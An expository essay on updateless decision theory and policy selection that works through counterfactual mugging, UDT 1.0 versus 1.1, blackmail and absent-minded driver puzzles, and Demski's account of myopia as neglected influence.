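# Policy selection in updateless decision theory, and whether it resolves myopia

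## What is updateless decision theory, and in what sense is an updating agent myopic?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows whichever plan looked best before it learned anything about its situation. In most theories of choice, the agent learns the facts first and then picks the best action given those facts. A UDT plan can prescribe different actions for different facts, but learning the facts does not change the probabilities the agent uses to judge the plan. The theory took shape in 2009 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Later work, called policy selection, extends UDT to agents that are uncertain about mathematics as well as the world. The agent reasons briefly, chooses a rule for using whatever it works out later, and then follows that rule.

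Updateless decision theory and policy selection both address a fault in agents that revise their beliefs and then decide by the revised beliefs alone. Such agents can make choices that their earlier selves would have paid to prevent. Abram Demski, who researches these theories, describes this fault as a form of myopia. How far policy selection corrects it is disputed.

### Prior, updating and policy

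An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it observes anything or thinks further. To choose under uncertainty, the agent usually computes expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If an agent cares only about money, a bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $4 on tails has an expected utility of $3.

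Updating means discarding the possibilities that new information rules out and deciding based on those that remain. Wei Dai gives an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that founded UDT. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores the answer. At the start, the right answer is 5/10. After one red ball is drawn it is 4/9, and after a second it is 3/8.

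A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. One example is "State the share of red balls among those left in the urn." An agent could find this policy before the first draw by asking which rule scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls might come out. It would then give the same answers as an agent that updates after each draw. So an updateless agent still responds to evidence. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy.

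The two procedures look like this, where w runs over the ways the world might be, P is the prior, U is utility and o is what the agent has observed:

- An updating agent picks the action a that maximises the sum of P(w | o) × U(w, a).
- An updateless agent picks the policy π that maximises the sum of P(w) × U(w, π), and then does what π prescribes for o.

Updating and updateless agents agree whenever the agent's response to one observation has no effect on what happens in the cases where it observes something else. The updateless agent's sum then splits into separate parts, one for each observation, so maximising each part maximises the whole. In the urn example, what the agent would have said after a white ball doesn't affect its score after a red one. The two agents can disagree when the cases affect one another.

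### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what the agent would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid on tails. Omega now appears, explains these rules, and reports that the coin landed tails. The agent must decide whether to pay.

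| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss | Value once the agent has seen tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is worth half of $10,000 less half of $100, which is $4,950. After the agent loses the toss, paying is worth minus $100, since the agent will never see the $10,000. Nesov rules out other reasons to pay, so only the agent's way of deciding can make it do so. The agent will not meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. The coin is deterministic, so even an agent that believes in many quantum worlds can't reason that it is collecting the prize in another branch. An agent with advance notice could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused Omega, but this agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed.

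The problem does not depend on a supernatural predictor like Omega. Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents a card game as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own losses give him a reason to state his honest belief, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. If she draws a low card, showing it looks like the obvious move, because Bob will say zero and she will lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a full dollar whenever she draws one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she always hides the card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents whichever card she has. To get this lower average loss, Alice must hide even a low card, giving up 25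 cents to reduce what she would have lost with a high one.

### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices are those its earlier self would have wanted it to make. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines an agent as dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, it ever strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment.

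The familiar failures involve time, as in what economists call hyperbolic discounting. A person who values a reward in inverse proportion to the wait prefers $100 in one week to $150 in two weeks. If both rewards are a year further off, the extra week hardly matters, and the same person prefers the $150. So a year ahead the person wants to wait for the $150, but takes the $100 when the time comes. Exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same factor for each week of delay, removes this reversal.

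It does nothing for counterfactual mugging, where the agent's valuation of money never changes and the inconsistency comes from what it has learned. The LessWrong entry considers the two leading theories of choice. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken them. Agents of both kinds refuse Omega on tails, though both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and simulating the copy. A causal agent will commit to paying only before the scan. After the scan, nothing it does can cause the copy to behave differently, so it declines even before anyone looks at the coin. An evidential agent will still commit after the scan, on the usual assumption that it takes its own choice as strong evidence of the copy's, and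 changes its mind only on learning that the coin fell tails. Updating fully explains the evidential agent's refusal, but the causal agent has an additional reason to refuse, which it would keep even if it never updated.

According to the entry, this analysis applies only if the agent is sure that it is not the copy in Omega's simulation. An agent that thinks it might be the copy may pay for that reason alone, since its answer might be what earns the $10,000.

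### Dai's proposal

Wei Dai published his answer on 13 August 2009. According to Timelines Wiki, the post does not use the name "updateless decision theory", which people gave the idea later. Similar ideas had appeared earlier in philosophy. The same timeline quotes a passage crediting Gauthier (1994) with advocating choice by "global policy selection".

Dai models an agent as a computer program S that receives an input X, comprising all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The agent cares about how a collection of other programs runs, and the physical world may be one of them. Some of these programs call S as a subroutine or contain something that behaves like S. For each possible output, the agent considers how all the programs would run if S returned that output on input X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never discards the programs that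 its input seems to rule out. It can leave a program out of the calculation only if the program does not depend on what S returns on X, and so contributes the same amount whatever the agent does. It must include any program that does depend on this output, even when the agent is plainly not in that program.

Counterfactual mugging can be written as a few lines of code, here with the sides of the coin swapped so that Omega asks for $100 on heads. In the tails run, nobody asks the agent for anything, but Omega's prediction routine computes what S would return on heads, and the balance rises by $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". The agent gives the two runs equal weight, so it pays. Omega need not be infallible. Paying costs $50 in expectation and gains $5,000 times the resulting increase in the probability that Omega predicts payment, so an increase of just over one percentage point is enough.

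Dai's theory makes two changes to ordinary decision theory. First, the agent does not update. Second, the theory changes what counts as a consequence of a choice, so that the output of S affects everything that computes the same function, even without a causal chain between them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates the two changes in a formal framework and shows that they have different effects. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, for example, whether an agent cooperates depends on what it counts as a consequence, and being updateless makes no difference.

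The same paper warns about the phrase "policy selection" and uses "updatelessness" instead, because evaluating whole decision rules rather than single actions is not enough. To act as it would have precommitted to act, an agent must also stop conditioning on its observations. In the last column of the table above, an agent that has seen tails can compare the policies "pay" and "refuse", but if it scores them with its updated probabilities, it gets minus $100 for paying and zero for refusing, so it refuses. Soares and Fallenstein use "policy selection" for theories that choose a policy before updating, which already includes both conditions. The difference matters when an agent picks its policy using early beliefs that already reflect some learning.

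Dai's agent uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate how the programs would run, and he acknowledged that he had not explained how the subroutine works. *Embedded Agency* argues that the recipe makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise, whereas a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes.

### Myopia as neglected influence

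In everyday use, myopia is about time. LessWrong's *Myopia* describes it as favouring short-term outcomes over long-term ones and, in the extreme case, considering only immediate rewards. An agent that refuses to pay Omega is not myopic in that sense, because paying would bring it no later benefit. It would refuse even if it valued future rewards as much as immediate ones.

Demski's wider notion of myopia comes from *Partial Agency*, a September 2019 post that he labels "very rough intuitions". He starts with several cases in which an agent's choice affects its results by more than one route, but the agent optimises along only some of the routes and ignores the others. An agent that optimises along every route would have "full agency". Any other agent has partial agency, one name for which is myopia.

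Demski's clearest example is the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to everyone else's. Suppose the other players know an agent's strategy and respond to it. Let u(a, b) be the agent's payoff when it plays strategy a while the others respond to strategy b. If the agent adopts strategy x, its payoff is u(x, x), which depends on both its own actions and how others respond to its strategy. The equilibrium condition holds the others' response to x fixed and requires only that no alternative y make u(y, x) larger than u(x, x). Demski points out that an agent choosing this way misses real advantages. In chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver whose opponent knows his strategy can win by going straight more often than he would in equilibrium.

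On Demski's account, updating is myopic in the same way. An agent that updates neglects some of its influence because it already knows how certain things turned out and "can't imagine them going differently". In counterfactual mugging, the disposition to pay loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads. After seeing tails, the agent gives heads a probability of zero and so ignores the gain, even though its disposition still determined what Omega would have done on heads.

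Demski thinks myopia is sometimes desirable. When our beliefs don't match the world, we want to change the beliefs, even though changing the world would also make them match. A predictor that nudged events towards its own forecasts would use more of its influence but be a worse predictor. He also suspects that full agency is an idealisation no agent quite reaches.

### Weights on rewards

In October 2019 Demski made part of this more precise. Suppose an agent makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards, and let f_n(i) be the weight that decision n gives to reward i. The objective is myopic if no single function f(i) gives the weights for every decision. If one function does, all the decisions aim at the same weighted total of rewards. Otherwise, the agent may sacrifice in decision 3 something it was trying to protect in decision 2.

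Hyperbolic discounting is myopic by this test, because the relative weight of two rewards shifts as they come nearer. Exponential discounting passes if we ignore a common scale factor. Its weights, c^(i−n) for some constant c, depend on n, but they equal c^i divided by c^n, and dividing all of a decision's weights by the same number changes no choice.

Demski uses "absolute myopia" for the special case in which f_n(i) is 1 when i equals n and 0 otherwise, so that each decision counts only the next reward. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a later post, gives a toy example in which pressing a button gains the agent 1 point now but loses it 10 points in the next round. An absolutely myopic agent presses the button every time. A hyperbolic discounter is also myopic, but it gives the later loss some weight and may well not press the button.

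Neither definition covers the mugging, where the neglected reward lies in a case that did not happen rather than at a later time. Demski recognised that his formula misses some failures. One involves Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a smaller, visible sum behind. An agent that discounts the future in an apparently consistent way might face this problem repeatedly, at very long intervals. Each time, it may want to take both boxes while wishing it could bind itself to take only one on all future occasions. The agent is then dynamically inconsistent, even though its weights on rewards look harmless.

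He therefore also considered a looser description, in which a myopic agent passes up certain Pareto improvements, meaning changes that make some of its decisions or cases better off and none worse off. A single mugging does not fit this description, since paying makes the tails case worse. But combining Nesov's version and Dai's version on the same coin does fit, with one Omega asking for $100 on tails and another asking on heads. An agent that pays whichever Omega asks nets $9,900 however the coin lands, because it loses $100 to that one and collects $10,000 from the other. An updating agent looks at the coin, refuses to pay, and always ends up with nothing. The drawback of this description, Demski says, is that it is purely negative, since it identifies what the agent fails to do but not what the agent is trying to achieve.

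The literature on UDT seldom uses the word "myopia". Neither Nesov nor Dai used it in 2009, and the usual terms are "dynamic inconsistency" and "updating". The link between UDT and myopia comes chiefly from Demski, although *Open Problems with Myopia* makes a similar one while discussing AI systems that people might want to keep myopic for safety. It separates "time-limited" myopia, which is about later rewards, from "decision-theoretic" myopia. A decision-theoretically myopic agent would refuse to pay in counterfactual muggings and would always reveal its low cards. The post notes that UDT agents would do the opposite, and counts this against them.

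### Four things an agent may wrongly hold fixed

The sense of myopia that bears on UDT, then, is choosing by only part of what one's choice influences. Holding something fixed while deciding is harmless when the decision has no bearing on it, and most of the world is like that. It is a mistake when the decision does have a bearing, and there are four places where agents in this literature are liable to make it:

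- Their own choices at other decision points. An agent that evaluates one action at a time may take for granted what it would do in some other situation, when the same reasoning settles both. Dai's original version of UDT had this weakness.
- Facts they have observed. The fall of the coin in counterfactual mugging is the standard case, and so is the low card in Alice's hand.
- Facts they have computed. Omega could use a distant digit of pi in place of the coin. An agent that works out the digit learns something that was true all along, and it may then neglect its influence on the case where the digit was different, just as it would with a coin. Demski wrote in 2019 that for this kind of uncertainty nobody knew how to be fully updateless, only how to be more so or less so.
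- Other agents' choices. Players in a Nash equilibrium treat one another's strategies as given. If the others can predict or inspect an agent's policy, what they do depends in part on which policy it adopts, and they may be reasoning about it in the same way.

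## Why choose a whole policy instead of one action at a time?

An agent that follows Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time and has to guess how it would respond to other inputs. If its payoff depends on the combination of its responses to different inputs, a bad guess can lower that payoff. Dai noticed this flaw in February 2010 and proposed UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses its responses to all inputs together.

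### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote both versions as formulas. X and Y are again the agent's input and output, and E is one complete account of how all the programs the agent cares about might run. U(E) is the value of E, and M is Dai's "mathematical intuition", which supplies the probabilities.

- In UDT 1.0, the agent takes its input X and computes EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E) for each output Y. It returns the Y with the highest value.
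- In UDT 1.1, the agent considers every function f from inputs to outputs and computes EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E). It finds the best function, f*, and returns f*(X).

M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on input X. M(f, E) is the probability that they would do so if the agent followed f on every input. Both sums include accounts in which the agent never receives X, so both versions are updateless. They differ in how much of its behaviour the agent treats as a choice.

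A UDT 1.1 agent can find f* before any input arrives. McAllister notes that if it remembers f*, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again. But with two possible outputs and ten possible inputs, it has to compare 1,024 policies, while a UDT 1.0 agent compares only two actions.

### The $10 or $20 game

LessWrong illustrates the difference with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. A simulation determines what the agent would have picked if the coin had landed the other way. The agent gets the amount it picked if the two picks match, and nothing otherwise.

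| Pick after heads | Pick after tails | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four rows and always picks $20. A UDT 1.0 agent that has seen heads chooses only its pick after heads. Suppose it treats its pick after tails as independent and gives probability q to that pick being $20. Picking $20 is then worth 20q and picking $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent picks $20 only if q is greater than 1/3.

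If q is 0.2, for example, the agent values $20 at $4 and $10 at $8, so it takes the $10. It would reason the same way after tails, so its low estimate of q turns out to be right, and it never discovers that it could have had twice as much. Including the tails case in the calculation does not help, because the pick after heads is also what the simulation would return after tails, so it has the same value there.

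If x is the probability of picking $20 after heads and y is the probability of picking it after tails, the expected payoff is 20xy + 10(1 − x)(1 − y). Raising x increases the payoff only when y is above 1/3, and raising y increases it only when x is above 1/3. An agent that starts with both at zero is trapped, because raising either one alone lowers its expected payoff, although raising both to 1 would double it.

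### Could better beliefs fix UDT 1.0?

The threshold of 1/3 depends on the agent treating its two picks as independent. An agent certain that they will match compares $20 with $10 and picks $20, even under UDT 1.0. So UDT 1.0 might seem to need only better beliefs about how the agent's choices are linked.

Dai's own counterexample makes this doubtful. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. If copy 1 believes that copy 2 will make the same choice, both options look worthless. If it believes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both options look equally good, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies, finds that two are worth $10, and breaks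 the tie by a fixed rule. Both copies use the same rule, so they choose the same policy, such as "A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2", and each gets $10.

A commenter on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a 2018 LessWrong post, argues that the difficulty is not just a matter of the tie-breaking rule. In the commenter's variant, both copies prefer the same one of the two successful arrangements, so there is no tie to break, but a UDT 1.0 agent still has no obvious way to prove that choosing a given option leads to any particular payoff. To solve the game, the agent has to use the fact that the copies receive different inputs.

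Defenders of UDT 1.0 pointed out that its formula places no such limit on M. An agent would win if its M assigned a high probability of success to A on input 1 and to B on input 2. Critics replied that this writes the solution into M. The defenders are right about what the formula permits, but they offer no way to arrive at such an M, whereas comparing policies finds the solution directly.

### The argument from blackmail

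Soares and Fallenstein argue for policy selection with a different kind of case, counterfactual blackmail. A researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy artificial agent and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has a virus that, once deployed, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is risk-averse and will deploy the virus only after becoming quite sure that the agent would pay.

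Once the virus is in place, an agent that follows causal decision theory pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and so deploys the virus. An agent that compares policies notices that the researcher would never blackmail an agent that refuses to pay, so it adopts a policy of refusing and loses nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein also give a general argument. An agent that selects policies can always behave as if it were updating, because "respond to each observation as an updating agent would" is itself a policy, but an updating agent can't always imitate a policy selector. So whenever the two choose differently, the policy selector does better, at least as judged before the observation. The argument assumes that we can list the agent's possible observations as well as its possible actions.

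They also describe a case, retro blackmail, in which policy selection is not enough. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code, and the agent then gets a chance to modify itself before the researcher uses that code to decide whether to deploy the virus. A causal agent reasons that the researcher is studying a separate instance of it, whose choices it can't affect. So it sees no benefit in binding itself to refuse, which might be very costly if the virus came anyway. On one way of modelling the problem, it would pay $49 million to avoid the modification. A causal agent therefore gives in even if it selects policies. To refuse, it must also count the effects of its choice on anything that runs or predicts the same algorithm.

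Counterfactual blackmail is a good argument against updating, but it doesn't show that an agent needs UDT 1.1, because a UDT 1.0 agent can also refuse to pay. When it evaluates refusing in response to the virus, it takes into account the case where the researcher predicts the refusal and leaves it alone. Only one of its responses matters, so it doesn't need to coordinate that response with others.

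### The dispute over functional decision theory

The same distinction underlies a dispute about functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. An agent following this theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks what would happen if that function gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the output is a policy, but they leave this detail out of their main presentation because, as far as they can tell, it matters only in dilemmas involving several agents.

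Critics answered with a problem that involves only one agent and a predictor. The agent will learn a fact O that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and will then choose action 0 or 1. The predictor knows the agent's source code but not O. It estimates p₀, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O is 0, and p₁, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O is 1. The agent's utility is p₀ − 100(p₀ − p₁)².

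The agent's utility is 1 if it always takes action 1 and 0 if it always takes action 0. But an agent that expects to take action 0 in both cases has no reason to change either response alone. Changing only what it does when O = 0 would give it −99, and changing only what it does when O = 1 would give it −100. It therefore keeps taking action 0, like the agent that keeps picking $10.

The critics added that coordination, amnesia and prediction can all present the same problem. Two people might wake, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and win $100 if they press different buttons. One person with amnesia might wake in the two rooms on successive days. Or a person might wake in one room while a predictor works out which button they would have pressed in the other. The policy "press A in the red room and B in the blue room" wins in all three cases.

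Some defenders of functional decision theory accepted that the original claim was wrong. They proposed the weaker claim that the policy step matters only in problems we can restate as problems with several agents who have to coordinate before they make their observations. This seems right, but only because it counts one agent facing different inputs as several agents. The policy step matters when the best response to one input depends on the response to another. Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Updateless decision theories* similarly describes the problems that suit these theories as those in which an agent's payoff depends on how it would behave given any input, including inputs it did not receive.

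### Evidence from an action and evidence from a policy

An agent might try to predict its other choices by treating its current action as evidence about them. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied agents that alternate between choosing actions and receiving observations in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. In their model, the environment has a hidden state s, which can contain facts about the agent that the agent doesn't know. In a single decision, an evidential agent considering action a treats the action as evidence about the hidden state, so it uses P(s | a). A causal agent uses P(s), because its action does not cause the hidden state.

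Evidential decision theory can be extended to a series of decisions in two ways, with the agent updating its beliefs either on its next action alone or on its entire policy. Everitt and colleagues find only one natural extension of causal decision theory. This makes sense because a causal agent ignores whatever its action reveals about the hidden state, so supposing more actions at once gives it no further evidence.

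The two evidential methods can give different answers in the $10 or $20 game. Suppose the agent thinks its other pick has a 40% chance of being $20 if it picks $20 now, and a 90% chance of being $10 if it picks $10 now. Its picks are correlated, but it values picking $20 at only $8 and picking $10 at $9. An agent that conditions on the policy "always pick $20" supposes that both picks are $20, so it values that policy at $20.

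Everitt and colleagues define the value of a policy as the reward it will bring after a given history, so even an agent that conditions on its policy updates on what it has observed. Their approach also requires the agent to give every action a positive probability, because it can't condition on an action it is certain not to take.

### The absent-minded driver

Dai discussed the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory, on LessWrong in September 2009. A driver's route has two identical intersections, and at either one he can't tell whether he has already passed the other. Leaving the road at the first intersection is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

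Before setting out, the driver can choose a probability p of continuing at any intersection he reaches. He leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so the policy's expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, compared with 1 if he always continues and 0 if he always leaves.

Now suppose he reaches an intersection and reconsiders. Under his plan, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so one natural way of assigning credence gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he holds that credence fixed and chooses the best p from here on, he maximises 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) and gets p = 1/3. A driver who reasons like this at every intersection has an expected payoff of 1 instead of 4/3. His mistake is to change his policy while keeping a credence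 derived from the old one.

He could instead assume that he will follow the plan at the other intersection and compare the two actions available here. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first intersection and 1 if it is the second, which averages to 1.6 under his credences. Leaving is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, which also averages to 1.6. The tie gives him no reason to abandon the plan, but he needs the policy calculation to see why he should continue with probability 2/3 in particular.

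Some ways of reasoning at the intersection do recover the original plan. The driver can let his credences change with p and divide the probability of each possible journey equally among the intersections on it. If he weights the value of each journey by these probabilities and adds up the results, he gets 4p − 3p² again. So an evidential driver can reach the right answer if he adopts a suitable rule for estimating where he is, but a driver who chooses a policy in advance doesn't need such a rule.

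UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 handle the absent-minded driver problem the same way. The driver receives the same input at both intersections, so the same output applies at both. If "continue with probability 2/3" is an allowed output, either version will find it.

### Ratifiable policies and learning

When the driver follows his best plan, neither action is better than the other. Philosophers call a policy like this ratifiable, meaning that the agent, given that it follows the policy, has no better action available than the ones the policy selects. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues use this idea in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (NeurIPS 2021) to work out what some learning agents can and can't learn.

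"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" studies value-based reinforcement learners in environments where rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. These learners estimate the future reward from each action in each state and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. For example, an experiment might randomly assign each self-driving car to drive carefully or aggressively each day and find that careful driving works better. But if other drivers learn that these cars are always careful, they may start cutting the cars off. The experiment measures the value of driving carefully on a given day, which may be quite different from the value of a policy of always driving carefully.

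Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Their theorem assumes that the learner eventually stops choosing actions it estimates to be clearly worse, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Under these assumptions, if the policy converges, it converges to one that is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. If the final policy included an inferior action in such a state, the learner would come to estimate that action's reward accurately and stop choosing it.

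A learner that can converge only to strongly ratifiable policies may be unable to learn the best policy. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to p, the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box yields 10p on average, and taking two yields 10p + 5. Two-boxing yields 5 more for any fixed p, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take two boxes, which earns 5. But the average reward of the whole policy is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box and earns 10.

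Bell and colleagues also analyse a coordination game whose payoffs have the same two-to-one ratio as the $10 or $20 game. The agent's opponent draws actions from the same policy as the agent. Three policies are strongly ratifiable: always choosing the better option, always choosing the worse one, and choosing the better one with probability 1/3. With prizes of $20 and $10, the mixed policy earns about $6.67 on average, less than either of the others. So the best policy here is ratifiable, but so are two worse ones.

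The result is weaker for learners that stop exploring. If the estimates need to be accurate only for actions the learner keeps taking, the final policy need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes have equal expected reward. Any policy that never randomises, including one-boxing, meets this condition. A learner may also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but in some of these environments standard learners can't settle on one.

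### Three objections to policy selection

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, considers whether it makes sense to choose a policy at all. This Oxford master's thesis has no printed date but probably dates from 2018, since it thanks participants in a 2017 summer programme and sets one example on 1 January 2018. Barnett defends policy-based causal decision theory, which values an action a as follows:

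EU(a) = Σ_o Cr(o | do(POLICY = π_{D,a})) × U(o)

Here o is an outcome, Cr is the agent's credence, and π_{D,a} means being the kind of agent that takes action a in decision problem D. The "do" means that the agent imagines setting its policy and traces the causal effects. Ordinary causal decision theory has the same formula with the action in place of the policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent's policy causes both its action and the prediction, so Barnett's agent takes one box.

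Barnett first considers the objection that agents control their actions but not their policies. Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of pairs, each matching a decision problem with an action. If an agent can choose freely in each problem, it is already choosing among policies. Besides, people usually defend one-boxing or two-boxing on principles that also apply to other problems.

Another objection is that policy selection answers a different question from the one the agent faces. A causal agent that knew it would face Newcomb's problem might well want to become a one-boxer beforehand, but that doesn't settle what it should do once the prediction has been made. Barnett replies that the theory still recommends an action in the problem at hand and changes only how the agent calculates the action's value. This shows that the theory addresses the right question, but it won't persuade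 a two-boxer that the answer is correct, because one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about how to calculate that value.

The remaining objection is that policy selection commits us to implausible principles about rationality. One worry comes from Derek Parfit's example of an armed robber who threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. It seems rational for him to make himself act irrationally. Barnett argues that what the man does after taking the drug is part of the best policy and is therefore rational too. The man still needs the drug because, without it, the robber couldn't be sure what his policy is.

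A second worry is that an agent might have to act as if it had made a sensible commitment when it may not have. Barnett's example is a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who preregistered last year gets a $100 discount, but the agent can't remember whether it did and assigns probability p to having preregistered. Joining is worth 50p − 50(1 − p), or 100p − 50, dollars, so the agent should join only if p is at least one half. But the best overall plan was to preregister and then join, and an agent that carried out its part of that plan would join however low p was.

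Barnett avoids this result by counting two policies as different only if they prescribe different actions in the current problem. The agent then has no control over whether it preregistered, and it calculates 100p − 50 like anyone else. Barnett considers the objection that this is ad hoc and replies that the example requires it. If the agent is truly uncertain about what it did last year, its present choice of policy can't determine what it did.

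This way of grouping policies can fail in the $10 or $20 game. Barnett includes the agent's observations in the description of the decision problem, so seeing heads and seeing tails are different problems. The agent's choice of policy after heads therefore doesn't determine its choice after tails. It has to guess that other choice, as a UDT 1.0 agent does, and if it treats the two choices as independent and thinks $20 unlikely enough, it will take the $10.

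## Why follow a policy that costs you in the case you are in?

An agent that has seen the coin land tails can admit that paying Omega was the better policy before the toss and still ask why that should matter now. To call its refusal myopic in any critical sense, we need a reason to think it should still count the heads case. The usual argument has three steps:

1. An agent that foresaw the game would bind itself to pay.
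2. A theory of choice is defective if the people who follow it would want to replace it.
3. So the agent should pay when Omega asks, even if it never bound itself.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Schwarz calls the corresponding claim about Newcomb's problem uncontroversial, though he thinks it is rational to take both boxes. The other two steps are harder to defend.

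### What if the agent can't bind itself?

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defend ordinary decision theory by blaming the agent's situation for her losses, using a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because one piece never changes whether the total she takes is finite or infinite. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

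Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve's reasoning is sound and that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Someone who refuses to pay Omega could defend the refusal in the same way.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. If we give Eve the power to bind herself, we give her extra options and so a different problem. That she would do well in the different problem doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in this one. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody would ignore a theory's bad results on the grounds that they arise only for agents who aren't omniscient. The excuse would work if every theory led unbound agents to disaster, and Meacham constructs one that doesn't. His "cohesive" theory scores a comprehensive strategy CS, which assigns an act to every decision problem, as follows:

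CoEU(CS) = Σ_w ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities, and ic(w : CS) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows CS. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes. This is very close to UDT 1.1. Meacham suggests reading the initial credences as those the agent ought to have with no evidence at all, since the credences it actually started with seem an arbitrary choice.

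### Theories that don't recommend themselves

The second step of the argument relies on a test that Brian Skyrms described in 1982. In Meacham's version, a decision rule recommends itself if the behaviour of an agent who follows the rule is among the strategies that the rule ranks highest. Some failures of this test don't count against the rule. For example, an alcoholic who expects to give in to temptation should stay away from a bar, even though the best strategy would be to go and not drink. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update correctly, keep the same values and follow the rule.

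Causal decision theory still fails in Satan's Apple, and evidential decision theory still fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. An evidential agent can see whether the large box holds the million, so it takes both boxes, and the predictor, expecting this, usually leaves the large box empty. Before seeing the boxes, the same agent would rank "take one box whatever you see" far higher than taking both.

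Meacham counts these failures only as a prima facie reason to look for another rule, which seems about right. A theory could be correct about which acts are rational and still leave its followers worse off. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, notes that if people burned followers of functional decision theory (FDT) at the stake, you would want your child to follow any other theory. Defenders of FDT dismiss such cases as unfair because the outcome depends on the agent's theory and not just on what the agent does or would do. Critics reply that nobody has defined "fair" without favouring one side.

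### Acting as if you had bound yourself

Even if we accept the first two steps, the third doesn't follow. Schwarz notes that an agent that has really bound itself makes no decision when the time comes and just carries out its plan. So we can't infer from its behaviour what an unbound agent, which does have to decide, should choose.

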